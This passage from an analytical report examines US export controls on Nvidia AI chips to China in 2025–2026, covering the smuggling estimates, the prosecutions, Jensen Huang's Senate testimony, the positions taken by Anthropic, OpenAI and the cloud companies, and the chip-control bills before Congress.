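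| Fiscal year | Revenue from China | Total revenue | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $12.3 billion | $60.9 billion | 20 percent |
| 2025 | $25.0 billion | $130.5 billion | 19 percent |
| 2026 | $19.7 billion | $215.9 billion | 9 percent |

Other figures circulate because Nvidia changed its method during fiscal 2026. Bullfincher's *NVIDIA Corporation's Revenue by Region* still gives the older figure for fiscal 2025, $17.1 billion, or 13 percent of the total.

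China's share of Nvidia's revenue halved in the year of the H20 ban, though mostly because Nvidia's sales grew so fast elsewhere. If Chinese customers had spent $25.0 billion again in fiscal 2026, their share would still have fallen to about 11 percent.

The H20 also accounted for surprisingly little of that year's Chinese revenue. Nvidia reported selling $4.6 billion worth before the ban and only about $60 million worth under the August licences. The other $15 billion must have come from other products, such as gaming cards and networking equipment, or from business outside China. Nvidia assigns revenue by where the customer is headquartered, so servers that a Chinese manufacturer sells in another country can count as Chinese revenue.

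Huang's claim that sales in China help to fund American research was reasonable in May 2025. A Chinese market of $50 billion equalled 38 percent of Nvidia's revenue in the fiscal year that had just ended, though Nvidia would not have won all of it. By late 2026 the claim was much weaker. In the quarter to October 2026, Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion and spent $9.2 billion on operating expenses, including research. It returned $28.1 billion to shareholders, three times its operating expenses. It forecast revenue of $130 billion for the following quarter, assuming no data-centre computing revenue from China, as 24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA Q3 2027* (2026) reports.

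Nvidia could pay for its research without China. Huang's worry about Huawei's research budget is more convincing, because Huawei has far fewer foreign customers to replace Chinese ones. Another $50 billion market is attractive to Nvidia's shareholders whether or not Nvidia needs the money for research.

### AMD's quieter position

AMD also wanted to sell in China, but its chief executive, Lisa Su, did not campaign for it as Huang did. She appeared before the Senate in May 2025 with executives from OpenAI, Microsoft and the cloud company CoreWeave. Asked about the race with China, she said, "They are certainly catching up," according to Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate*. The executives mostly asked for more energy, easier construction of data centres and protection from a patchwork of state laws. In Tech Brew's account, the executive who talked about export policy was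 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith.

AMD did much the same as Nvidia, applying for licences and accepting the 15 percent payment. But it had less at stake. Its initial charges from the April ban were about $800 million, less than a fifth of Nvidia's. AMD could also let Huang do the arguing, since the government treated the two companies alike at each step and AMD stood to benefit from any concession he won.

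Huang's argument about CUDA would also have been odd coming from Su. AMD wins customers by persuading them that they can leave Nvidia's software without much trouble, and if that is true, Chinese developers can leave it too.

### Huang's testimony a year later

Huang returned to Washington on 3 December 2026 in a much weaker position. He had resigned as chief executive in November and got the job back the same month (ABC News, *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy*, 2026). When the Senate Banking Committee questioned him about smuggling, he accepted that computers with Nvidia's chips were reaching China that way (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). In her opening statement, Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused him of having spent years raising profits at the expense of national security (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's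 Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026).

Huang's prepared testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), was more cautious than his earlier statements. He still wrote that the United States is best served when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology, and that American buyers should get the best chips first and in larger numbers than buyers in any other country. But he did not ask for permission to sell to China. He mentioned "earnest policy debates" about China, said the government sets policy and promised that Nvidia would comply. He also admitted that until recently he had not understood Nvidia's place in geopolitics clearly enough.

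Huang had expressed much the same principle, that America comes first, at CSIS a year earlier, so it was not a concession to the senators. There he put keeping sensitive technology from adversaries first, supplying American companies second and competing around the world third. Putting America first still allows large sales to China. Even if Nvidia sold China as many H200s as the BIS volume limit allows, America would have more of them, and its labs would already be using newer chips. Anthropic, which wants the American lead to be as long as possible, would consider that many H200s far too many.

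## Nvidia's attacks on Anthropic and the evidence on smuggling

Nvidia mocked Anthropic for writing about chip smuggling. Nineteen months later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate that computers with the company's chips were reaching China. Anthropic had written about smuggling on 30 April 2025, in a summary of its comment on the diffusion rule. It wrote that China had sophisticated smuggling operations and that some documented cases involved chips worth hundreds of millions of dollars. It said smugglers' methods included "hiding processors in prosthetic baby bumps and packing GPUs alongside live lobsters".

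An Nvidia spokesperson told news outlets the next day that American firms should innovate rather than "tell tall tales" about people smuggling "large, heavy, and sensitive electronics" in such ways. Nvidia also accused Anthropic of trying to manipulate regulators to win in AI (Nolan, 2025, *Nvidia slams Anthropic for telling 'tall tales'*). Anthropic stood by its submission and said national security was "bigger than the interest of any single company". Its spokesperson called smuggling and shell companies a well-documented problem but didn't repeat the lobster example.

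Nvidia's reply wrongly implied that the case for large-scale smuggling depended on these two anecdotes, though the anecdotes were much weaker evidence than Anthropic had suggested.

### The baby bump and the lobsters

Both incidents happened. On 25 November 2022, Chinese customs officers stopped a woman crossing from Macau to Zhuhai. She said she was five or six months pregnant, but her belly looked bigger than that, and the officers found 202 processors and nine smartphones on her, according to Bloomberg's *Woman With Fake Baby Bump Caught Smuggling Computer Chips Into China* (2022). In *Smuggler Hid Over 200 Alder Lake CPUs in Fake Silicone Belly*, Liu identified the processors from a photograph as Intel desktop chips of a kind popular for gaming. They were not AI chips, and Anthropic could have known this because the Wccftech article it cited names the Intel chips in its headline.

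The lobster case came five months later, on 28 April 2023, when customs officers in Hong Kong stopped a private car leaving by the bridge to Zhuhai and Macau. The occupants had declared the car empty, but the boot contained about 280 kilograms of live lobsters and 70 graphics cards. Hong Kong Customs (2023) valued the lobsters and cards together at about HK$600,000 ($76,500, according to Tom's Hardware's *Smugglers Hid 70 Graphics Cards Among 617 Pounds of Live Lobster*). The cards were Nvidia Quadro K2200s, a 2014 model that sold for about $160, according to PC Gamer's *Two men are facing jail time after trying to smuggle GPUs*.

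That identification may be wrong. Seventy cards at $160 each would be worth $11,200, which leaves about $65,000 for the lobsters, or $233 per kilogram. That seems high even for live lobster. But the cards cannot have been H100s either. Even if the lobsters had been worth nothing, each card would have been worth less than $1,100, and an H100 cost about $23,500 by the figures in Anthropic's own comment.

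The smugglers in both cases were probably avoiding tax. China charges 13 percent VAT and Hong Kong charges none, as Club386's *Core blimey! Smuggler straps 306 CPUs in girdle* points out. So Anthropic was wrong to present the incidents as ways of getting around export controls, and Nvidia was wrong to call them tall tales. (Reporters also had some trouble with the story. The National (2025) traced both anecdotes to a 2022 article, although customs did not find the lobsters until 2023.)

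Anthropic's full comment also described an operation that sent 53,000 banned American chips to China through a South Korean company between 2020 and 2023, but this example has a similar problem. The chips were worth $12 million, an average of about $226 each, so few of them can have been AI chips. The operation also began two years before the first AI chip controls.

Anthropic also cited better evidence in its comment. A case in Singapore involved servers worth $390 million, and a press investigation found several smuggling operations doing deals of more than $100 million each. Nvidia would have had much less to ridicule if Anthropic had put these examples in its summary and left out the lobsters.

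### Huang and Amodei

By the summer of 2025 the two chief executives were arguing about each other's motives. At the VivaTech conference in Paris in June, Huang said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said. He claimed Amodei thought AI was so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Anthropic denied that Amodei had ever said this. On the Big Technology podcast in July, Amodei called Huang's claim an outrageous lie and said he wanted a "race to the top", in which AI companies compete to adopt good safety practices.

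Huang's version was unfair, at least about the export policy Amodei wanted, because keeping chips from Chinese labs would protect OpenAI and Google from competition as much as it would protect Anthropic.

Amodei could exaggerate too. In January 2026, days after the new BIS rule on the H200 took effect, he said at the World Economic Forum in Davos that selling such chips to China was a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. But Chinese companies use Nvidia's chips for things like online shopping, while nuclear weapons have hardly any peaceful use. The comparison makes more sense to someone who shares his belief that a data centre full of these chips may soon do the work of millions of brilliant people.

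Neither man added anything to the evidence on smuggling in these exchanges. The best evidence came from researchers and prosecutors.

### How many chips

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, published in June 2025 by the Washington think tank CNAS, estimates that smugglers probably took about 140,000 AI chips to China in 2024, though the number could have been anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Its median estimate is that smuggled chips supplied about 10 percent of the computing power for training that China acquired that year, with a range of 1 to 40 percent.

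Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so the researchers modelled two ways of getting them to China:

- Shell companies buy fairly small numbers of chips from resellers in third countries and send them on.
- Smugglers set up a real cloud company as a front, place large orders with server makers or chipmakers, and send part of each order to China.

For each unknown, such as the number of front companies or the size of their orders, the researchers chose a plausible range, based on known cases where they could. They then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly drew a random value from each range and calculated the total. The simulation shows how much the total could vary, but it cannot correct for a badly chosen range.

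Most of the known cases came from the press. Six news outlets had found evidence of large-scale smuggling, including a $120 million order for servers with 2,400 H100s. Sellers told reporters that they used shell companies and labelled shipments as tea or toys. CNAS also found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a total stock of around 100,000 H100s. It warned that these data were patchy and probably unreliable. Sellers can also advertise chips they don't have.

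Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) put the total much higher, partly because it also covered 2025. It estimated that by the end of that year smugglers had brought China computing power equal to 660,000 H100s, with a 90 percent chance that the figure was between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The median is about a third of China's total AI computing power, and three times the roughly 220,000 H100s' worth that Epoch AI estimates China got from all the H20s it imported legally before the April 2025 ban.

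Epoch AI estimated the number in two ways. First, it added up the reported cases of chips leaving legitimate supply chains, discounted them for false or exaggerated allegations, and scaled up the result to account for undiscovered cases. This gave a median of about 530,000. Second, it multiplied the number of sellers in China by their likely sales and added chips that buyers had smuggled for themselves, which gave about 700,000. The final estimate combines the two.

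The weakest part of Epoch AI's estimate is its allowance for undiscovered cases. Epoch AI assumed that journalists and officials had found about a quarter of the smuggling, but that the share could be anywhere from 10 to 80 percent. Known cases would have to be multiplied by 10 if the share is 10 percent, but by only 1.25 if it is 80 percent. Epoch AI based its central guess partly on how often tax evasion and corporate fraud are detected, and it is hard to say whether chip smuggling resembles either.

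For 2024 alone, Epoch AI's median estimate was 169,000 chips, not far from the CNAS figure. The two estimates only partly corroborate each other, because Epoch AI took its ranges for the number of Chinese sellers in 2024 and their usual sales from CNAS.

### Charges and convictions

The cases on Epoch AI's list involve chips equivalent to about 282,000 H100s in total. Nearly 90% of that total comes from two cases that, as far as the public record shows, no court has decided. The table compares them with the main case in which the defendants have admitted guilt.

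| Case | Goods | Epoch AI's count, in H100s | Legal step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hao Global, a Texas company, and Alan Hao Hsu | at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, including attempted exports | 1,776 | guilty pleas, October 2025 |
| A co-founder of Supermicro and two others | $2.5 billion worth of servers | about 141,000 | indictment, March 2026 |
| Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company | about 50,000 chips that are unaccounted for | about 111,000 | criminal investigation, still open in November 2026 |

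Hsu and his company admitted smuggling chips between October 2024 and May 2025, according to the Department of Justice. His case was part of an investigation called Operation Gatekeeper, in which prosecutors also charged two other businessmen, Benlin Yuan with conspiring to violate export controls and Fanyue Gong with conspiring to smuggle goods (Arnold & Porter, 2025). Epoch AI counts 1,776 chips for Hao Global, less than 1 percent of the total on Epoch's list.

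Supermicro, a Californian company, builds servers with Nvidia's chips. Prosecutors say that one of its founders, an employee and a contractor sent American-assembled servers through Taiwan to another company, where workers repackaged them for China. They did not charge Supermicro itself, as CRN's *Supermicro Co-Founder, Two Others Charged In Alleged Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Operation* notes. The US attorney, Jay Clayton, alleged "a tangled web of lies, obfuscation, and concealment" when the Department of Justice announced the case.

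The $2.5 billion is the value of everything that went to the intermediary. The indictment specifically alleges that servers worth $510 million reached China, all of them in April and May 2025. It also alleges that the intermediary had nowhere to put so many servers and that most of them went to China, so Epoch AI assumed that between half and all of them went there.

By November 2026, the Trump administration had charged 17 people in six semiconductor smuggling investigations, according to a joint statement by the Departments of Commerce and Justice (2026). The departments cited "billions of dollars' worth" of chips. Most of that sum must come from the Supermicro case, and prosecutors would still have to prove it.

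### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, founded in 2023, had by November 2025 imported at least $4.6 billion of hardware containing at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs. When Nvidia catalogued the equipment at Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. Epoch AI, which takes these figures from press reports, treats the missing 50,000 as possible smuggling. The chips could also have been in storage or at a site Nvidia did not visit, so Epoch AI allows that Megaspeed may have sent none of them to China.

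According to the joint statement, the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. The same month, BIS agents and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

Singapore's police found no offence but gave Alice Huang a warning and barred her from returning to the country, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Investigations in Singapore continued.

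Alice Huang is also why Congress took such an interest in Megaspeed. American intelligence officials reportedly suspect her of ties to Chinese intelligence. Jensen Huang acknowledged that he had a relationship with her while Megaspeed was buying billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia's chips, and that he had not told Nvidia's board or the government. He denied giving her confidential information and said he had not believed she was a spy. The relationship raises a fair question about whether Nvidia treated Megaspeed less strictly than other customers, but it is not evidence that Megaspeed smuggled anything.

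### What Huang said in 2025 and under oath

On 17 May 2025, four days after the government announced the withdrawal of the diffusion rule, Huang told Bloomberg News in Taipei, "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion." He argued that the hardware was too big to smuggle easily and that customers knew the rules and monitored themselves (Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia CEO Sees No Evidence of AI Chip Diversion Into China* (2025)). Fortune also reported his example, the Grace Blackwell system, which contains up to 72 GPUs and weighs nearly two tons.

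By then there was plenty of evidence of smuggling. The New York Times, The Wall Street Journal and The Information had all reported on it in 2024, and in February 2025 Singapore had charged three men with fraud in the $390 million case. Smugglers also didn't have to move anything that weighed two tons, since Nvidia's chips also come in ordinary servers and as separate cards. Epoch AI's list includes a college student who dealt in six A100s. If the Supermicro indictment is right, servers worth hundreds of millions of dollars were on their way to China during the same weeks that Huang was speaking.

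But on 3 December 2026 Huang told the Senate Banking Committee under oath, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Two days earlier, House members had interviewed him in private for more than 11 hours. CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips* (2026) reported that he mostly answered "I do not recall" or "I don't know".

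Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of having misled investors and the public with his earlier denials. Huang replied, "It was not a lie," and said he believed that Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. But in Taipei he had made the broader claim that there was no evidence of diversion by anyone, which was wrong whatever he believed about Megaspeed. Whether he was lying depends on how closely he had followed the news about Nvidia's chips.

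Huang's main defence was that Nvidia had never knowingly sold to smugglers. In his written statement, he said he believed Nvidia had "not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting" or would divert them. He told the senators that Nvidia's chips go to computer makers and then to cloud providers and data centres, and that the smuggling happens several sales later, with "our customers' customers' customer", as quoted in AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

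This is plausible for much of the trade. A shell company that buys a few hundred chips from a reseller in Malaysia may never come to Nvidia's attention. It is less convincing for Megaspeed, a large customer whose data centres Nvidia inspected itself. Huang said that computers often stay in their boxes for weeks or months before anyone installs them, and that Nvidia's inspectors thought Megaspeed "didn't want us to look at all the boxes". Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, then put Megaspeed on the no-sale list.

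The Commerce Department's request for Nvidia's records on Megaspeed may have been a further reason for that decision, since the government's chronology places it only a month earlier. The date Nvidia became suspicious could matter legally, because under the export rules a seller "knows" something if it is aware of a high probability of it, and a seller who deliberately avoids finding out is not protected. *'Troubling and potentially telling'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that a Republican senator has asked for the Commerce Department's letters to Nvidia, which would show what the company was told and when.

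Huang still says that Nvidia has found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, though Nvidia is investigating. He also said that Nvidia has created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence, and that its chief security officer will report directly to him. He said the company has also developed Fleet Intelligence, a system that helps locate its chips.

Of these, Fleet Intelligence could make the most difference, because it does not depend on a customer opening the boxes. CNAS had recommended similar software in June 2025, which would let a chip's owner prove that the chip is not in China. A chip still in its box cannot report its location, but an owner who had to prove the location of 136,000 chips every few months would have trouble explaining why 50,000 of them never reported theirs. Congress has been considering the Chip Security Act, which would require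 such checks.

### Why the scale matters

Since Huang's testimony, both sides have agreed that smuggling happens. Its scale is still very uncertain, which makes it hard to judge what the controls achieve.

The H20 ban is a good example. By Nvidia's own count and forecast, it cost the company $10.5 billion in H20 sales over two quarters. Epoch AI counts $18 billion worth of H20s as about 220,000 H100s, so the ban kept roughly this much computing power from China:

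10.5 ÷ 18 × 220,000 ≈ 128,000 H100s

The Financial Times found that smugglers sold more than $1 billion worth of AI chips in China during the ban. Epoch AI converts this to about 44,000 H100s, which would make up for about a third of the loss. But Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling in 2025 is 480,000 H100s, or about 120,000 a quarter, which would make up for nearly all of it. Some of these chips would have reached China without the ban, so both comparisons probably make the ban look less effective than it was. Still, the ban was either a serious setback for Chinese AI companies or a fairly minor one, depending on which figure is closer to the truth.

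Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, so export controls make Chinese AI more expensive even when smugglers get around them. But CNAS cites a September 2024 Financial Times report that Nvidia's AI chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States, which is some evidence against a severe shortage.

If many chips are being smuggled, Anthropic can argue for better enforcement, as it did in 2025. There is room for it, since CNAS estimates that smugglers made about $140 million from just three reported cases, while BIS had $55 million a year to enforce all its export controls. Nvidia could reply that legal sales would take business from smugglers, and Epoch AI notes that demand for smuggled chips seemed to fall when Washington lifted the H20 ban. But the smugglers' most popular product that summer was the B200, a Blackwell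 chip far more powerful than the H20, and nobody in the administration was offering to let Nvidia sell it to China at full strength.

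## OpenAI, the cloud companies and the bills in Congress

Nvidia and Anthropic each kept one position on China through 2025 and most of 2026, but OpenAI's changed. OpenAI competes with Chinese labs as directly as Anthropic does, and in early 2025 it also asked for strict controls. By October 2026, congressional aides were complaining that OpenAI no longer helped them, but a few weeks later Bloomberg reported that it was backing their effort to pass export laws. The aides wanted laws because an administration can change its own export rules quickly, as Trump's had done with the H20.

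### OpenAI's statements

In March 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each sent the White House proposals for the AI Action Plan. OpenAI wanted to keep the diffusion rule's three groups of countries but move more countries into the top one. China would stay in the bottom group, under "strict export controls" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *OpenAI goes quiet on China chip controls, in a win for Nvidia*). OpenAI wrote more than Anthropic about persuading other countries to adopt American AI, and treated export policy partly as a way to win customers.

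Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified to the Senate on 8 May 2025, a day after news broke that the administration planned to drop the diffusion rule. He said he was glad to see it go. He accepted that some limits would still be necessary, but he wanted the United States to win the competition to spread AI worldwide rather than try to stop the spread. In two months OpenAI had gone from proposing changes to the rule to welcoming its end. Its change of position concerned countries like Poland and India, and Altman did not ask for sales to China.

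In August, a week after Trump described his deal with Jensen Huang over the H20, Altman expressed doubts about the controls on China too. CNBC asked him whether he found it reassuring that fewer chips were reaching China. "My instinct is that doesn't work," he said. He thought the government might restrict the wrong thing, or that China would build its own chip factories or find another way around the restrictions.

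Altman also said that Chinese competition had influenced OpenAI's decision to publish the weights of two models that month, because the world might otherwise have built mostly on Chinese open models. Huang shared this worry, but he wanted to sell chips to Chinese developers, which Altman did not propose. Someone who thinks that chip controls can be evaded could just as well ask for stricter ones, or for controls on chipmaking machines.

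Stan lists two later documents as signs that OpenAI's public position softened. In October 2025, the company asked the White House to loosen some export rules for AI safety testing. This is weak evidence, since a lab could want easier safety tests and still oppose every sale of chips to China. The federal framework for AI that OpenAI proposed in June 2026 is stronger evidence. Its only line on the subject was a call to "strengthen export controls", and it did not mention China. By then the administration was licensing H200 sales, and a House committee had approved bills to restrict such exports, so OpenAI had an obvious opportunity to say more.

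On 20 October 2026, Politico reported that OpenAI had stopped pushing for strict limits on chip sales to China, citing unnamed congressional aides and lobbyists. One aide said the company used to be on their side but its position had become "a bit more fuzzy". A lobbyist said the company had "got the message" and that nobody wanted to challenge the president then.

The claim that OpenAI had gone quiet is consistent with its June framework. The explanation for its silence is less certain, because it rests on one anonymous lobbyist's view of the company's motives. OpenAI may also have had a commercial reason to avoid a quarrel with Nvidia, which had invested in it. The aides had been counting on OpenAI's support and may have hoped that a critical article would help them regain it.

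About three weeks later, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI supported the effort in Congress to limit China's access to AI chips (Seyfferth, *OpenAI unterstützt Kongress-Initiative gegen Chip-Exporte nach China*, 2026). Huang had just resigned over his relationship with Alice Huang, the former Megaspeed executive. On 12 November, House Speaker Mike Johnson said there was "a developing consensus in Congress" for limiting chip exports to China (Reuters, *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction*, 2026).

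OpenAI therefore publicly backed restrictions after doing so had become much less risky. It may have believed in them all along, and in the statements described here it never asked the government to let Nvidia sell the H20 or H200 to China. But over the summer it would have been much less useful than Anthropic to a lawmaker who needed help.

### The GAIN AI Act

Lawmakers who want new chip controls usually try to attach them to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill. Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century, so a measure that reaches the final text is very likely to become law, even if the president would have vetoed it as a separate bill.

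In 2025 their main proposal was the GAIN AI Act, championed by the Republican senator Jim Banks. Before selling a controlled chip to China, Nvidia would have had to certify that it had offered the chip to American customers first. The bill also declared that US policy was to refuse licences for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more, which is about twice the H20's TPP and less than a third of the H200's.

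Supporters argued that every advanced chip sold abroad was one American companies could not use, according to Mondaq, a website that publishes law firms' articles. Opponents doubted that American buyers faced much of a shortage and warned that strict controls would push friendly countries towards other suppliers. Nvidia said it never deprived American customers to serve foreign ones and that the bill addressed a problem that did not exist. In December 2025, Huang told reporters the bill would do the United States even more harm than the diffusion rule.

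Nvidia had a point about the H20, because an American company would hardly want one when it could buy a much better chip. But different AI chips compete for the same kinds of memory and factory capacity, so an order from China can delay an American one even if the customers want different products.

Two trade associations also wrote to Congress against the bill in September 2025. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), which represents chip companies, called the bill an unprecedented expansion of export controls and said its requirements "would be impossible to comply with as a practical matter". The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI, 2025), a broader group of technology companies, argued that the bill would complicate licensing, put more strain on BIS and make it harder for the Trump administration to promote American technology.

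Both letters raised a real difficulty: if American demand always exceeds supply, a seller can never honestly certify that no American is waiting, so a rule that puts American buyers first becomes a ban. But "impossible" was probably too strong. Since January 2026, BIS has required Nvidia to certify that H200 sales to China will not delay any American order. That test is not identical to the one in the letters, but Nvidia sold some H200s to China under it.

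Some of Nvidia's biggest customers disagreed with it about the GAIN AI Act. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Microsoft publicly supported the bill and that officials from Amazon's cloud business had privately told Senate staff that they supported it too. Anthropic also backed the bill.

The Senate included the GAIN AI Act in its version of the defence bill, but the House did not, and the negotiators left it out of the final text in December 2025. Nvidia had lobbied to have it left out, with the White House's support, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. Within days, Trump announced he would allow sales of the H200.

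### What the cloud companies wanted

Microsoft and Amazon had a commercial reason to support the GAIN AI Act. Both buy enormous numbers of Nvidia's chips, and the bill would have put them ahead of Alibaba and Tencent in the queue. They could have supported it for that reason alone, without any opinion about China's military, so their support does not show that they opposed selling chips to China. Amazon's position is also less certain than Microsoft's, because the evidence for it is a newspaper's account of private conversations.

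Microsoft's best-known request on export policy, in February 2025, was about limits on sales to friendly countries. It is hard to say whether either company would have supported a bill that banned sales to China without giving American buyers any advantage.

Google stated its position most clearly in its March 2025 submission for the AI Action Plan. It accepted the diffusion rule's national security aims but said the rule placed too heavy a burden on American cloud companies. It also asked for balanced export controls and more resources for BIS. The submission did not address whether Nvidia should sell the H20 to China. The Wall Street Journal reported that neither Google nor Meta had taken a position on the GAIN AI Act.

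Meta and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, have no clear public position on chip sales to China. In 2025, Meta mainly asked the government not to restrict open-weight models. Both companies train models that compete with Chinese ones, so they would presumably gain something if Chinese labs had fewer chips, but they left it to Anthropic to campaign for that.

### The three bills of 2026

After the GAIN AI Act failed, supporters of tighter controls turned to three other bills, each targeting a different way China could get computing power. The terms below are as Faisal reported them on 4 December 2026, after months of negotiation.

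| Bill | Senate sponsor | What it controls | Main terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Jim Banks | sales of advanced AI chips | no sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months; 30 days for Congress to block licences for other advanced chips |
| Chip Security Act | Tom Cotton | chips after they leave the United States | location tracking or inventory monitoring |
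| MATCH Act | Pete Ricketts | machines for making chips | allies get 150 days to match US controls; foreign toolmakers need US permission to service restricted machines in China |

All three sponsors are Republicans, but Democrats supported the bills just as strongly. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, co-sponsored the MATCH Act, and Elizabeth Warren backed all three. She summed up the bills as no chips for China, no chipmaking equipment for China, and a tag on every chip that leaves the United States.

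#### The AI OVERWATCH Act

The AI OVERWATCH Act was partly a response to the H200 decision. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 2 on 21 January 2026, according to American Compass, a conservative think tank that supports it. The BIS rule allowing H200 licences had taken effect six days earlier. The early version described in Tom's Hardware's *Congress wants veto power over Trump administration for AI chip exports* would have required both Congress and the Commerce Department to approve the sale of anything more powerful than the H20. Under the weaker version negotiated by December, an H200 licence would go ahead unless Congress acted against it within 30 days.

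That may not be much of an obstacle. FDD Action (2026), a group that lobbies for a hard line on China, described the bill as treating chip exports like foreign military sales. To stop an arms sale, Congress has to pass a resolution that the president can veto, so in practice it needs two-thirds of both chambers. It has never stopped a sale this way. If the chip bill works the same way, lawmakers will get 30 days' notice of each licence and a chance to embarrass the administration, but the president will nearly always be able to approve the sale.

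The ban on Blackwell-class chips is stronger, because it would not depend on a later vote. Nvidia already could not sell these chips to China at full strength, so the ban would mainly limit the president, who had said in August 2025 that he might allow a weakened Blackwell. Whether a weakened version would count as "Blackwell-class" depends on the limits in the final text. Senator Jim Banks presented this as loyalty to Trump, saying in a press release from his office, *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), that the bill would "reinforce President Trump's policy". The White House apparently disagreed, since Lawfare notes that its AI adviser, David Sacks, criticised the bill.

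Accounts of the 18 months differ. *Anthropic breaks from major tech group over chips* (Curi, 2026) describes them as a review period that lawmakers had shortened from two years, and reports that ITI called even the shorter period "an eternity". In the December terms, 18 months is the minimum length of the ban, and Congress has 30 days to review other sales. Eighteen months is a long time for a chip company, which may replace its best product in that time, but it is short compared with the three to five years over which Dario Amodei wants to widen the American lead.

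The December version also restricts remote access, in language backed by Senator Dave McCormick. A separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would have given the Commerce Department similar powers, according to Reuters. BIS had already imposed its own limits on 19 November. A law would give such limits a firmer basis and make it harder for this administration or the next to abandon them.

#### The Chip Security Act

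The Chip Security Act, which deals with smuggling, had the broadest support. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026. Cotton's version would require advanced chips to have a way to verify their location, and exporters to notify the government if a chip leaves its intended location or is tampered with, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). An amendment that the House Rules Committee (2026) published in June would have given the Commerce Department a year to require "chip security mechanisms" in exported chips.

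By December the bill required location tracking or inventory monitoring. Inventory monitoring could turn out to be much weaker. When Nvidia catalogued the equipment at Megaspeed's sites, it learned that about 50,000 chips were missing but not where they were. If the Commerce Department accepted that sort of inventory in place of tracking, it could learn that a company's chips were missing but not whether they had gone to China or to a nearby warehouse.

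ITI's main objection was that tracking would damage trust in American products. It wrote that the bill would do harm even if it only made foreign buyers think that Washington was gaining more control over those products. The worry was reasonable, since Beijing had already questioned Nvidia about supposed backdoors in the H20, and buyers in India or the Gulf might have similar suspicions. But Nvidia weakened the argument on 30 November 2026, when it announced that specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to use Fleet Intelligence, its monitoring software, which can track processors for US government audits. If foreign customers accept that requirement from Nvidia, a law requiring something similar may not drive many of them away.

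#### The MATCH Act

The machines that make advanced chips come largely from allied countries, mainly from ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. The MATCH Act would direct the Commerce and State departments to persuade these countries to adopt American restrictions on sales to China. If they refused, the United States would apply its own export controls to their companies.

An early draft of the bill would have banned toolmakers from servicing restricted machines already in China. Negotiators replaced the ban with a requirement to get American permission. This matters a great deal to ASML, which expected China to provide about 20 percent of its revenue in 2026. The Dutch government objected to the bill on ASML's behalf, and ITI argued that the bill would damage American diplomacy.

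Anthropic had asked for much of this in its December 2025 Senate testimony. The MATCH Act should also appeal to anyone who accepts Huang's warnings about Huawei, because Huawei can replace Nvidia only if Chinese factories can make enough chips, and the bill is meant to prevent that. Nvidia would lose no chip sales to China under the bill, yet it belonged to the association that asked Congress to drop it.

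### Anthropic leaves the trade association

In January 2025, ITI urged the Biden administration not to issue the diffusion rule, Freifeld reported for Reuters. It later opposed the GAIN AI Act. On 3 September 2026, it led industry groups in a letter asking the Armed Services Committees of both chambers to remove the AI OVERWATCH, Chip Security and MATCH Acts from the defence bill. ITI argued that the bills would hurt American companies in world markets.

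Anthropic was a member of ITI but supported all three bills. It quit ITI over the letter, as Curi reported on 8 September. ITI replied that Anthropic had left because of "the broad consensus position of the ITI membership" against the bills, and that its members agreed the bills would undermine the American technology stack. ITI's members included Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and AMD.

Anthropic's exit is good evidence of its own position, since the company gave up its membership in a well-connected lobbying group over these bills. The exit also fits a pattern, as Anthropic had already disagreed with OpenAI and Google over AI safety legislation, and that summer it was the only major company not to sign directly a letter supporting open-weight models.

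The letter is much weaker evidence about the companies that stayed in ITI. *Written Testimony of Mike Flynn* (Flynn, 2026) says ITI represents 80 companies, and few of them can have cared equally about all three bills. A member that disagrees has little reason to resign if it wants ITI's help on taxes or data protection. In its 2025 letter against the GAIN AI Act, ITI said it was expressing its members' collective opinion, not the position of any particular member.

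The events around that letter show how large the difference can be. Freifeld named Amazon and Microsoft among the companies that ITI represented in January 2025. ITI opposed the GAIN AI Act that September, but by November Microsoft supported the bill publicly and Amazon reportedly supported it in private. OpenAI may be another example, since it belonged to ITI when the group attacked the three bills in September 2026 but, according to Bloomberg, supported Congress's effort about ten weeks later. Either OpenAI never agreed with ITI's letter or it changed its mind that autumn.

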